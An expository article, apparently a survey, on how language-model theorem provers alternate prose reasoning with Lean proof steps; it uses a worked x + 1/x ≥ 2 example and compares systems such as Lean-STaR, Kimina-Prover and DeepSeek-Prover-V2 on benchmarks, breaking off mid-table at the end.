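# Interleaving natural-language reasoning with Lean proof steps in language-model mathematics

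## Informal reasoning, Lean proofs and the tasks that join them

Language models can do mathematics in ordinary prose or in a formal language such as Lean, where a proof is code that a computer checks step by step. Interleaving means alternating the two, so that a sentence of reasoning can guide the next formal step and the result of that step can guide the next sentence. Researchers have tried it for proving theorems, translating mathematics into formal language, and working out what the theorem should be.

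Finding the least value of x + 1/x when x > 0 involves all three tasks. The answer is 2, and the proof on paper is short. Squares of real numbers are never negative, so (x − 1)² ≥ 0, which expands to x² + 1 ≥ 2x. Dividing by x gives x + 1/x ≥ 2, and the value is 2 at x = 1.

### Chain of thought and its gaps

When a model writes out reasoning of this sort before its answer, the text is called its chain of thought. A model produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before, so later steps can use an intermediate result that has been written down. In prose, the writer can also try a value, drop an idea or skip a routine calculation.

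That freedom lets errors through. One sentence of the proof above divides an inequality by x without saying that this is valid only because x is positive. Without that condition the conclusion is false, since x = −1 gives −2. Any reader will supply the missing reason here, but in a long argument a reader may assume a step is justified when it is not. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened with the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres: after four years of review the referees would say only that they were "99% certain", and a formal verification effort of about a decade followed.

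Models that grade prose have the same trouble. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a solution that applied Hall's theorem, a condition for pairing every member of one group with a different member of another, to a graph the student had defined wrongly, so the theorem could not be validly applied. A model grading by plain chain of thought added up credit for each item of the marking scheme and missed that the wrong definition invalidated the later steps. Sampling more grades did not help, because the samples clustered tightly.

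### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Most of this research uses Lean. According to the Lean reference manual, Leonardo de Moura launched Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft Research.

Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the programming sense, and a proof as a program of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) explains that people rarely write these programs by hand. They instead write tactics, commands that build the program in stages. Lean converts the tactics into one finished program, the proof term, and a small trusted component called the kernel checks that term, not the tactics. The worst outcome of a bug in a tactic is therefore a confusing error message, according to Lean's *Tactic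 Proofs*.

Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, the large community library of formalised mathematics. It held more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in September 2026, according to *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026). A proof can cite any of them without enlarging the program that checks it, and the whole library rests on three axioms, as *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out. *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to evaluate prose proofs, notes that a claim is easier to formalise when Mathlib already has the objects and background facts it needs. The x + 1/x problem needs only real numbers, squares and inequalities, all of which Mathlib has.

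### Finding the answer and stating it

Conjecturing means producing the claim to prove. Sometimes that is a new theorem, but here it is the number the question asks for. The model doesn't need a proof at this stage. It might reason that the value is 2 at x = 1 and 2.5 at both x = 2 and x = 1/2, that a large x makes the first term large and a small x makes the second term large, and that the minimum is therefore probably 2, at x = 1.

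Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of mathematics into a formal language, comes next, and it needs the answer. Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *Conjecturing*, make the point with the question "What are the real roots of x² − 4x?". Take the set of roots out of the Lean statement and no conclusion remains, so there is nothing to prove. With the answer 2 in hand, the example becomes:

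```lean
import Mathlib

theorem least_value :
    IsLeast {y : ℝ | ∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ y = x + 1 / x} 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads Mathlib. The second names the theorem, and the claim follows the colon. The braces describe the set of all real numbers y for which some real x satisfies both 0 < x and y = x + 1/x, which is the set of values that x + 1/x takes when x is positive. `IsLeast` is Mathlib's term for a least element, which LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Order.Bounds.Defs* defines as a number that belongs to the set and is less than or equal to every member. The words `:= by` open a tactic proof.

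`sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles a file containing it with a warning, but any theorem that depends on it remains unproved, because `sorry` invokes an axiom, `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. According to the Lean manual, the editor's check marks appear beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms least_value` lists every axiom the theorem `least_value` relies on, including `sorryAx` if part of the proof is missing.

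A common variant defines the answer separately from the theorem. The translation prompt in *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025) asks for such a definition, here `abbrev least_value_answer : ℝ := 2`, and recommends `IsLeast` for questions about minimum values. Test writers can then hide the answer by blanking out one line, without changing the rest of the statement.

### Proving it, one tactic at a time

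In the complete proof below, the lines that begin with two dashes are comments, which Lean ignores. They contain the thought a model might write before each step.

```lean
theorem least_value :
    IsLeast {y : ℝ | ∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ y = x + 1 / x} 2 := by
  -- Two things to show: 2 is a value, and no value is smaller.
  constructor
  -- The value 2 occurs at x = 1, because 1 + 1/1 = 2.
  · exact ⟨1, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
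  -- Any other value comes from some positive x. Call it x.
  · rintro y ⟨x, hx, rfl⟩
    -- The square of x - 1 cannot be negative.
    have hsq : 0 ≤ (x - 1) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (x - 1)
    -- The excess over 2 should be that square divided by x.
    have hdiff : x + 1 / x - 2 = (x - 1) ^ 2 / x := by
      field_simp
      ring
    -- A non-negative number over a positive one is non-negative.
    have hquot : 0 ≤ (x - 1) ^ 2 / x := div_nonneg hsq hx.le
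    -- So the excess over 2 is non-negative, which is the claim.
    linarith
```

At every point in a tactic proof there is a proof state: the goals still to prove, each with the hypotheses available for it. A tactic changes the state or fails. `constructor` splits the single goal into two, one for each half of the definition of `IsLeast`. The `exact` line closes the first of them by supplying the number 1 together with proofs that 0 < 1 and that 2 = 1 + 1/1, both of which `norm_num` finds by arithmetic. `rintro` then takes an arbitrary value, unpacks the x behind it, and leaves this state:

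```
x : ℝ
hx : 0 < x
⊢ 2 ≤ x + 1 / x
```

The first two lines are the hypotheses and the last is the goal. Each `have` proves an intermediate claim and adds it to the hypotheses without changing the goal. `sq_nonneg` and `div_nonneg` are Mathlib theorems, and `hx.le` weakens 0 < x to 0 ≤ x. `field_simp` clears denominators, and `ring` proves the polynomial identity that remains. `linarith`, which handles linear arithmetic, combines `hdiff` and `hquot` to close the goal.

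Most of the work in the Lean proof is handling division. Beyer (2021) posted almost this inequality on the Lean community's chat forum, in *Lean's way of simple term transformations*, describing it as easy on paper and hard in Lean. Mario Carneiro replied that "the hard part is dealing with the division". The condition on x also has to be explicit, because Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0. To clear a denominator, `field_simp` must first prove that it is not zero. Mathlib's *Discharger for field_simp tactic* lists the four methods `field_simp` tries, and one of them, `positivity`, can obtain x ≠ 0 from `hx`, the hypothesis that states the reason the prose proof left out.

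Small changes to a problem can make its Lean proof much longer. *Visored* (2026) prints a hand-written Lean proof of a closely related inequality, x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2. The proof takes about twenty lines because the writer must also supply facts about the square root and suggest which square to use.

Mistakes in the model's reasoning show up quickly. If the model had written (x − 1)²/x² in `hdiff`, `ring` would have failed and Lean would have reported an error at that claim.

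### Where prose and Lean can alternate

The comments above are the finest-grained form of interleaving, with a thought before each tactic or short group of tactics. The prompt in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) similarly asked for explanatory comments before each line of code. Its sample proof also includes the current proof state as a comment, so the model reads Lean's list of what remains to prove.

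Prose can instead accompany each claim. In the example, a model could write a short paragraph of argument for each of the three claims, `hsq`, `hdiff` and `hquot`, and add no prose between the tactics that prove them. *ProofCompass* (2025) gives a model a prose proof and a list of formal `have` statements and asks for steps that match the statements one to one. If the prose and the Lean do not match, the prompt tells the model to change only the prose. Writing prose for each claim suits people who outline a proof first and fill in the parts later. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes this habit and a second one, simplifying the goal tactic by tactic.

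At the lemma grain, the intermediate claims become theorems in their own right. The identity in `hdiff` could stand alone:

```lean
lemma excess (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) :
    x + 1 / x - 2 = (x - 1) ^ 2 / x := by
  sorry
```

Lean can now check that the main theorem follows from `excess` before anyone has proved `excess`. The LEAP system of Kung and colleagues works this way. When a direct proof fails, a general-purpose language model drafts a plan in prose and turns it into a proof sketch, a formal outline in which only the newly proposed lemmas may contain `sorry`. If the sketch compiles, the system repeats the process on each lemma.

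The coarsest arrangement switches from natural language to Lean only once. A model writes a whole argument and then a whole Lean proof, or mathematicians finish a paper and formalise it afterwards. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026), give instructions for the second case, with prompts meant for self-contained papers of under 150 pages.

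Prose and Lean count as interleaved if they alternate by tactic, claim or lemma and later prose can take account of earlier Lean. A single handover from prose to Lean does not count, because the reasoning is finished before any formal step exists to correct it. Lean-FIRE, which Sivakumar and colleagues call interleaved, is one borderline case. It pairs each prose step with a fragment of Lean, but the model completes all the prose first, so the Lean cannot affect the prose. Whether Lean runs during the alternation also matters. A model can write a commented proof in one pass and have Lean check it only at the end, or it can stop after each step and read the new proof state.

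A model can also alternate between prose and Lean while translating a problem into Lean, without proving anything. In a sample from *ReForm* (2025), the problem is to find the x that minimises x² − 14x + 3. The model writes a Lean statement that includes the answer, 7, goes back over the question's wording in prose, and then writes the statement again.

### Compiling, meaning and the benchmarks

If a finished proof without `sorry` or added axioms compiles in Lean, the formal statement follows from its hypotheses. The compile check does not show that the statement is the one intended, so a Lean proof can be correct while the prose beside it is wrong.

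It is easy to formalize the example incorrectly in Lean code that still compiles. If natural numbers replace the real numbers throughout, Lean's division drops remainders, so 1/2 is 0. The least value is still 2 and the theorem is still provable, but it is about a different function. A theorem stating only that 1 ≤ x + 1/x for every positive x is also true and provable, but it gives the wrong answer to the question. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* includes a milder case, a 1983 competition problem that asks for a minimum value, which is 12. The Lean theorem states that the expression is at least 12 but not that it ever equals 12.

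A failed or timed-out Lean proof is also ambiguous, and *FaithSieve* treats it as inconclusive because the natural-language reasoning may be correct and the prover too weak to find a proof.

Checking that a translation preserves the original meaning is less certain than checking that it compiles. Sivakumar and colleagues compile each translation, then use Lean tactics to try to prove it equivalent to a reference statement, a test that rejects some correct translations. They also use back-translation, in which one model turns the Lean back into prose and another compares that with the prose version of the reference. People can also learn to compare meanings. Liehr and colleagues practised on pairs of Lean statements, one faithful and one with a subtle error that a language model had inserted.

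Which check a benchmark needs depends on its task:

- miniF2F is a set of 488 formal statements of school-level competition problems, and a model has to prove them.
- PutnamBench draws on the Putnam, a hard North American undergraduate competition. Sivakumar and colleagues count 640 problems in prose and Lean, 355 of which can also appear with the answer withheld.
- ProofNet pairs 371 undergraduate-level theorems in prose with Lean statements, and researchers use it mostly to test translation.
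- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. As a benchmark it usually tests informal reasoning, and only the final number counts.

In proving tasks, people have fixed the statement in advance, so compilation is enough to check a proof. Tan (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that a proof either compiles or doesn't, with no partial credit. Translation also requires checking that the meaning is preserved. Scores on the proving benchmarks have risen fast. Tan reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, and by June 2026 Kung and colleagues were calling both miniF2F and PutnamBench saturated.

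## The case for thinking in words before each formal step

A finished Lean proof lists the tactics that worked but not the reasons for choosing them. In the proof that x + 1/x is at least 2 for positive x, the key line introduces (x − 1)². Someone working on paper finds this square by noticing that the minimum occurs at x = 1 and looking for a square that vanishes there. Without comments, a reader can't tell from the code why the proof uses (x − 1)² rather than (x − 3)².

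Before 2024, provers mostly learned from formal proof code split into pairs of a proof state and the tactic that came next. In *Lean-STaR*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that this training ignores a lot of informal information, because the thinking people do as they work through a proof never reaches the source file. A model trained only on these pairs has to go from goal to tactic in one step. They instead trained a model to write a short thought before each tactic.

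Another argument is that people have written far more mathematics in prose than in Lean, and a prover that reasons in prose can draw on it. *Aristotle* (2025) gives this as a reason for combining prose reasoning with Lean. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students, with machine-checked proofs. It writes most of its proofs in Lean and has a separate solver for plane geometry.

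One objection to writing a thought before each tactic is that the thought can't add facts about the problem, because the model writes it from the same proof state it would otherwise use to pick the tactic directly. The thought also doesn't affect whether a given tactic closes the goal. Writing it might still split one hard prediction into two easier ones, but only an experiment can settle whether it does.

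### Lean-STaR's hidden variable

Lin and colleagues write the idea as a formula:

π(a | s) = Σₜ π(a | t, s) · π(t | s)

Here s is the proof state, a is the next tactic and t is a thought. π(a | s) is the probability that the model produces tactic a in state s. It equals the probability of writing t times the probability of choosing a after t, summed over all possible thoughts. The thought is a hidden variable because the Lean proof contains only the states and tactics.

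Suppose that in the x + 1/x proof the model has a 0.3 chance of writing a thought about a square that vanishes at x = 1. After that thought, it picks the right tactic with probability 0.5, and after any other thought, with probability 0.05. The overall chance of the right tactic is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185, of which the thought about the square contributes 0.15. In practice, the model writes one thought and then one tactic without computing the sum, and over many drafts the tactics appear in the proportions given by the formula.

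Training such a model requires triples of state, thought and tactic, but Mathlib contains no thoughts. Lin and colleagues first showed GPT-4 a few examples and asked it to reason forward from the state, but it did badly. They then gave it both the state and the tactic from each step of the human proof, and asked it to write the reasoning that would lead from one to the other. They call this retrospective rationale generation. They told GPT-4 to write at most two sentences that start from the goal and do not name the tactic, so that the text reads as if someone had written it before choosing the tactic. GPT-4 produced 52,438 thoughts this way from 17,256 proofs.

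A model that already knew the outcome wrote these thoughts as plausible reasons. They don't record how anyone found the proof, and they contain no false starts. Some are barely reasons. In the prompt's sample answer, the goal is to show that the preimage of a whole space under a continuous partial function is open, and the tactic applies the continuity hypothesis to the whole space. The sample "reasoning" is that continuity makes the preimage of every open set open, including this one, which restates the tactic in English.

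Training then had three stages. Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned InternLM2-Math-base-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 231,240 pairs of state and tactic to get a baseline without thoughts. They then fine-tuned the baseline on GPT-4's annotated steps and called the result Lean-CoT. The last stage was expert iteration, which trains a model on its own successful attempts. Lean-CoT made 32 short attempts at each theorem in the training library, Lean checked which attempts were complete proofs, and the successful steps, including their thoughts, became new training data. The first round yielded 32,231 steps and took about four days on eight GPUs. A second round added 19,324. The name Lean-STaR comes from the Self-Taught Reasoner, an earlier method that trained a model on its own correct reasoning.

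Expert iteration rewards only completed proofs. Nothing checks the thoughts, so a wrong thought before a tactic that works goes into the training set along with the good ones.

### Why the usual search broke down

Earlier provers typically looked for proofs by best-first search. The program keeps a list of proof states that it has reached but not yet explored. It picks the state with the highest score, has the model generate a batch of tactics (32 in these experiments), runs them in Lean and adds the new states to the list. A state's score depends on the probability the model gave to the text leading to it, averaged over tokens (the small pieces in which a model writes text).

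Adding thoughts made this ranking less effective. Best-first search solved 30.7% of miniF2F's test problems with the baseline model but only 25.4% with Lean-CoT. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the averaged probabilities. This is plausible because a tactic may be only a handful of tokens while a thought is a sentence or two, so the average mostly measures how predictable the prose is. A useless step with a stock phrase could therefore outrank a helpful step with an unusual idea.

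*Aristotle* gives a related reason for avoiding such probabilities: they penalise any action that has several equivalent wordings, since each wording gets only a share of the total, and a thought can have a great many wordings. Harmonic's search instead samples several actions from the model at each state and uses how often each one appears, along with a learned estimate of how provable each state is. Aristotle searches well with thoughts, which suggests that the problem in Lean-STaR was the ranking rule and not the combination of search with prose.

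Lin and colleagues replaced ranking with sampling, which doesn't require a score for the quality of the prose. Sampling makes 32 independent attempts at each problem. In each attempt, the model writes a thought and a tactic, Lean runs the tactic, and the model continues from the new state. If Lean rejects the tactic, the model tries another from the same state, up to 50 tactics.

### How much the thoughts added

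The miniF2F test set has 244 problems, so each percentage converts into a count. The sampling figures are for 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | Sampling | Problems solved | Best-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no thoughts | 29.5% | 72 | 30.7% |
| Baseline plus one round of expert iteration, no thoughts | 30.7% | 75 | not reported |
| Lean-CoT, with GPT-4's thoughts | 32.8% | 80 | 25.4% |
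| Lean-STaR, one round of expert iteration | 34.0% | 83 | 26.2% |
| Lean-STaR, two rounds | 34.8% | 85 | 26.2% |

Adding thoughts let the model solve eight more problems, and two rounds of expert iteration added another five. The second row is the important control. A model can improve by training on its own successful proofs whether or not they contain prose, so the fair comparison for one round of Lean-STaR is one round without thoughts. Lean-STaR solved 83 problems and the version without thoughts solved 75, again a difference of eight.

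A gain of eight problems out of 244 is small but probably real. Lin and colleagues give a single figure for each model, with no range. Repeated runs of *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* give a rough idea of the noise. Their standard deviation was about half a percentage point, or one problem, but those runs allowed 128 attempts each, and fewer attempts would vary more. The gain also appeared on 320 Mathlib theorems that the model had not trained on, where the baseline proved 98, Lean-CoT 114 and two-round Lean-STaR 126. A stronger starting model, InternLM2-Math-plus-7b, solved 111 problems with thoughts and 105 without under the same control.

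Switching to that stronger starting model raised the no-thoughts baseline from 72 problems to 101, a gain more than three times as large as the one from adding thoughts. Neither version of Lean-STaR solved any of the 20 IMO problems in the set.

The benefit of thoughts depended on making many attempts. With one attempt per problem, Lean-STaR solved 53 problems and the baseline 51. With 64 attempts, Lean-STaR solved 88 and the baseline 74. If thoughts made each tactic much more likely to be right, the gap should be clear at the first attempt. Lin and colleagues suggest that thoughts make the model's outputs more varied, so that further attempts try new approaches where the baseline would repeat itself. The comparison favours Lean-STaR in one respect, because both models get the same number of attempts and Lean-STaR writes much more text in each. But the baseline gained only two problems when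 it went from 32 attempts to 64, so enough extra attempts to match Lean-STaR's text would probably not have closed the gap.

One of the printed proofs contains a thought with an arithmetic mistake. The proof still compiles because the next tactic, `nlinarith`, which extends `linarith` by multiplying hypotheses together, does the calculation itself. Lin and colleagues present this as an advantage of pairing a language model with a symbolic tool, and it is, since the tool made the error harmless. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning in the thought matters, because a correct calculation would have done no better. At most, the thought steered the model towards finishing with an arithmetic tactic.

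Their proof that an equation from a 1990 AIME problem has the solution x = 13 raises the same doubt. It uses four general-purpose tactics in a row, and the accompanying thoughts mention manipulating the expressions and isolating x but contain no algebra. Lin and colleagues did not run a test with irrelevant text of the same length or with thoughts shuffled between problems. Such a test would have helped to separate the effect of the thoughts' content from that of the extra computation they allow.

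### From a thought per tactic to one long chain

Lean-STaR stops at every tactic so that Lean can return the new state. Many provers instead write the whole proof at once, which is faster and needs far fewer exchanges with Lean. Within weeks, *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* applied the idea of thoughts to whole-proof generation. Its developers had noticed that models reason in careful steps when they write prose but tend to apply a series of powerful tactics when they write Lean. They therefore used a second model to add a full prose solution at the top of each training proof and further comments between the tactics.

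The developers then tested the finished prover with two prompts, one asking for reasoning and one not. At 128 attempts, it solved 51.6% of miniF2F's test problems with reasoning and 50.5% without, a difference of about three problems. On ProofNet's 186 test problems, the difference was about one. This is less than Lean-STaR's gain, but this experiment measures only the value of writing the reasoning at proof time. The same model answered both prompts after training on both styles, so it could use whatever it had learned from the comments either way.

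By 2025, models no longer attached each thought to a single tactic. OpenAI's o1 had popularized models that write a very long chain of thought before answering, in which they try things, find mistakes and backtrack. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (Wang, Unsal and colleagues, 2025) brought this approach to Lean. Project Numina and the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimina-Prover together.

In slides also titled *Kimina-Prover Preview*, Li (2025), a co-founder of Numina, describes provers that go step by step as strong but dependent on a complicated search that takes a lot of compute, and provers that write whole proofs as fast but poor at deep reasoning that requires backtracking. To address both weaknesses, the Kimina team "flattened" the search into a single chain of thought. The model writes out, one after another, the alternatives that a search program would explore as branches, and abandons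 the bad ones itself.

The team calls its format the formal reasoning pattern. A response has a thinking section, in which prose alternates with fragments of Lean, followed by the complete Lean proof. For the x + 1/x problem, the model might write that the excess over 2 looks like a square divided by x, give the `have hdiff` line with an attempt at proving it, check whether x can be zero, cite `hx`, and go on to the next claim. Roughly the same fragments should then appear in the final proof.

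According to *Kimina-Prover*, a talk abstract from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the model generates full proofs without feedback from Lean. Lean-STaR received the true proof state before every thought, but Kimina-Prover has to infer the state in its own text, and an early mistake can invalidate everything after it.

### How Kimina-Prover learned the pattern

The team started with Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose open model with 72 billion parameters. Training needed a large supply of formal problems, so they built a separate model to translate competition questions into Lean statements. To teach the pattern, Li reports, the team fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written in the required format. They also mixed in informal mathematics data to improve how the model reflects on its own work.

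The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many proofs, Lean checks them, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. On its own, this process tended to destroy the format, which Li calls "format collapse". The team therefore filtered out responses whose thinking lacked Lean fragments or did not cover the final code. Numina's *Kimina-Prover-RL* (2025), an article about a simplified public version of the training system, describes checks that reject thinking sections that repeat themselves or have too few Lean fragments, and that score how well the fragments match the finished proof. A response that fails these checks gets no reward, even if its proof is valid.

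Kimina-Prover Preview solved 52.9% of miniF2F with a single attempt per problem, 68.9% with 32 and 80.7% with 8,192, well ahead of earlier provers. By July 2025 a fuller release reached 84.0% with 32 attempts, according to Numina's *Kimina-Prover-72B*. These scores were records at the time, but the benchmark has since saturated.

The gap between Kimina-Prover's 68.9% and Lean-STaR's 34.8%, both at 32 attempts, is not clean evidence for the long chain of thought, because too much else had changed. Kimina-Prover has ten times as many parameters, a newer base model and much more reinforcement learning, and the Numina team had corrected some of the miniF2F statements. Only an ablation would isolate the effect, and neither the paper nor the later releases include a score for the same model trained without the pattern.

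The team's evidence is circumstantial. Wang and colleagues found that bigger versions of the model did clearly better, which earlier provers had not shown. Li's slides show the 72-billion-parameter model scoring almost eight percentage points higher than the 7-billion one at 1,024 attempts, and list informal reasoning and the flattened search as possible causes. That is a reasonable guess, since a larger general model knows more mathematics in prose and the pattern lets it use that knowledge. Nobody has tested it by scaling up a prover that lacks the pattern.

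Li also reports that scores rose as the model learned to write longer responses, but length is an unreliable sign of better reasoning. Numina noticed that GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, artificially lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. The team switched to a variant that removes this bias, and responses still grew longer.

In August 2025 Numina released a 1.7-billion-parameter model that solved 76.2% of miniF2F at 32 attempts, beating the 72-billion-parameter preview from April. The smaller model had learned from proofs written by the big July model and then gone through its own reinforcement learning. Like the preview, it thinks before it writes the final proof, so the improvement must come from the training and the data rather than from thinking first.

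### Signs that the prose earns its place

In *Aristotle*, the model writes a hidden chain of thought before each action and varies its length with the difficulty of the goal. It then writes the tactics together with informal comments. The hidden chain disappears after each step, so the comments are the only part of the earlier thinking that the model can still read later in the proof.

At the start of training, Harmonic forced its model, Aristotle, to write comments. After Harmonic dropped this requirement, the model kept writing them nearly everywhere, even though proof success was the only reward. Harmonic concludes that this informal reasoning improves the search. This is better evidence than anything from Kimina-Prover, where the reward enforced the format throughout training. But the comments may have persisted through reinforcement learning only because they were harmless, and Harmonic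 gives no score for Aristotle without them, so how much they help remains unknown.

A model can also find the right idea in prose and never try it in Lean. Bailey (2025) opened *Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread* on the Lean community's chat forum to discuss the July model. One user there, Fred Rajasekaran, had asked the model to prove that the integral of √(4 − x²) from −2 to 2, divided by 2π, equals 1. After some failed attempts, the model found the right substitution, x = 2 sin θ, on page 9 of its output, but it never tried to write that substitution in Lean. The next sixty or so pages repeated the same passage in a loop. On a second try it got further but still did not produce an error-free proof. Bailey, who is on the Kimina team, replied that he had seen such loops before and thought them a general problem with language models.

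Another participant in the thread argued that a long chain of thought helps when the model has only one attempt at a proof, but that shorter ones are better when it can check its work in Lean and revise, because the feedback comes sooner and more often. Some newer provers let the model choose how long to think before checking. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) includes two prompts for proving a theorem. One asks the model to think step by step and then write the proof, and the other also gives it a Lean compiler that it can call while it is still thinking.

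## The case for planning in words and formalising piece by piece

A thought before a single tactic, as in Lean-STaR, only has to suggest the next move. A long proof also needs a plan that sets out which intermediate claims to prove and how they combine. Language models are much better at working out such arguments in prose than in Lean. Kung and colleagues tested this on 60 olympiad-style problems. Human experts graded the prose proofs of Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.2% on the easier half and 17.6% on the harder half. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro proved only 20.0% of the easier half and 3.3% of the harder half in Lean, even with 128 attempts at each problem.

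Lean does not help choose a strategy, but it checks every detail, and its tactics can finish routine algebra. The proposal is therefore for the model to decide in words which claims lead to the theorem and state them in Lean without proofs. A prover, which may be another language model or an ordinary search program, then proves each claim separately.

An example with invented numbers shows why the gaps help. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a prover gets each one right 70% of the time. It gets all ten right in one pass about 3% of the time, so eight passes give it roughly a 20% chance of a complete proof. If it can instead try each step eight times and keep what works, the chance is above 99%, for about the same amount of generated text. The calculation assumes that the planner has already found the right ten steps.

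This argument supports sketches but does not yet support planning them in prose, because a model might choose equally good claims while writing the Lean sketch directly. Few experiments separate the benefit of sketching from the benefit of prose.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, built an early system of this kind for Isabelle, another proof assistant. It has three stages:

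1. **Draft.** Someone supplies a proof in prose. Either a person wrote it, or a language model produces 100 different drafts for the problem.
2. **Sketch.** Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, turns the draft into a formal outline with gaps. Its prompt contains three worked examples, and it copies each piece of the draft into the outline as a comment above the matching formal claim.
3. **Prove.** An automated prover tries 11 common tactics on each gap. If they all fail, it calls Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that hands the goal to five external theorem provers. One unfilled gap makes the whole attempt fail.

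One example is the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1. The draft starts from (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0, expands it and multiplies by 28 to get 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0, and observes that 25/28 is less than 1. The sketch states these steps as a chain of formal claims, and the automated prover has to justify each step from one claim to the next.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on the 244 test problems in miniF2F, which also has an Isabelle version, and removed the method's parts one at a time.

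| Setup | Solved | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Automated prover alone | 20.9% | 51 |
| Sketches with no prose proof | 34.0% | 83 |
| Sketches from human proofs, no comments | 36.5% | 89 |
| Full method, human proofs | 39.3% | 96 |
| Full method, drafts from the largest model | 38.9% | 95 |
| Human proofs, but Codex must write the full Isabelle proof | 30.3% | 74 |

The full method solved 45 more problems than the automated prover alone. Sketches without any prose account for 32 of these, and adding prose accounts for the other 13. Allowing gaps also mattered more than the prose, since the method solved 22 fewer problems when Codex had to write out every detail.

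The machine drafts came from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, and worked almost as well as human proofs. With 200 sketches per problem they worked slightly better, leading to solutions for 209 of the benchmark's 488 problems, compared with 203 for human proofs. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the drafts, since a single human proof may leave a gap that the automated prover can't fill, while one of many machine drafts may avoid it. For example, a 1959 IMO problem that asks for a proof that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is always in lowest terms was solved using a Minerva draft but not using the human proof.

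A draft did not have to be correct to be useful. Jiang and colleagues read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to complete Isabelle proofs and found that 29 were entirely correct, 16 contained a clear mistake, and 5 were nonsense that restated the conclusion. The system had mostly ignored 13 of the 21 bad drafts, and the automated prover had found those proofs by itself. In the other eight, Codex had dropped or repaired the wrong step. Of the 27 drafts for problems that the automated prover could not solve without help, 21 were fully correct and none was nonsense. A sound draft seems to matter most on problems where the system needs a plan.

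The method depended heavily on Isabelle's automation, because a sketch is useful only if its gaps are small enough for the prover to fill. Jiang and colleagues chose Isabelle partly because no other proof assistant had a tool as effective as Sledgehammer. Drafts from the 540-billion-parameter Minerva did little better than drafts from the 62-billion one, which suggests that the later stages were by then limiting performance. A failed sketch never led to a revised draft, so the method moves from prose to formal proof only once and does not interleave them in the sense used here.

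### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and gaps that a model fills

Lean had no Sledgehammer, so Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used a second language model to fill the gaps. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese company DeepSeek's general-purpose model, first analyses the theorem in prose. It then splits the proof into steps and writes each step as a Lean `have` statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. For the inequality x + 1/x ≥ 2, such a sketch could be:

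```lean
theorem at_least_two (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) : 2 ≤ x + 1 / x := by
  have hsq : 0 ≤ (x - 1) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have hdiff : x + 1 / x - 2 = (x - 1) ^ 2 / x := by sorry
  have hquot : 0 ≤ (x - 1) ^ 2 / x := by sorry
  linarith
```

The program turns each `have` into a lemma of its own, with the earlier claims added as hypotheses. The third becomes:

```lean
lemma third_step (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x)
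    (hsq : 0 ≤ (x - 1) ^ 2)
    (hdiff : x + 1 / x - 2 = (x - 1) ^ 2 / x) :
    0 ≤ (x - 1) ^ 2 / x := by
  sorry
```

A small prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove each lemma. Once it has proved them all, the program combines their proofs into a proof of the original theorem. The lemmas also serve as training problems, both with and without the earlier claims as hypotheses. They are easier than the original theorems, which matters because a prover that fails at every hard theorem gets no signal to learn from.

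The division of labour worked well on its own. Over the course of training, DeepSeek-V3 planned the proofs and the small prover filled in the gaps, and together they solved 220 of miniF2F's 244 validation problems. The finished model, nearly a hundred times the size of the small prover, solved two of the remaining 24 with 8,192 attempts at each.

Ren and colleagues then trained one model to do both jobs. They picked hard problems where the small prover had failed on the whole problem but had proved every lemma. For each problem, they joined the lemma proofs into a full proof and attached it to DeepSeek-V3's original reasoning, which gave them a few hundred examples. Unlike the thoughts that GPT-4 wrote for Lean-STaR, this reasoning came before the proof.

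During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model's final proofs often departed from the lemmas in its plan. Ren and colleagues therefore penalised the model early in training for leaving out any planned lemma. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems with many steps, but give no score for a model trained without the penalty.

The finished model can answer with or without a written plan, depending on the prompt. The miniF2F columns give the share of test problems solved for each number of attempts. PutnamBench then had 658 problems, and the model made 1,024 attempts at each.

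| Model | Plan first? | miniF2F, 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 8,192 attempts | PutnamBench solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
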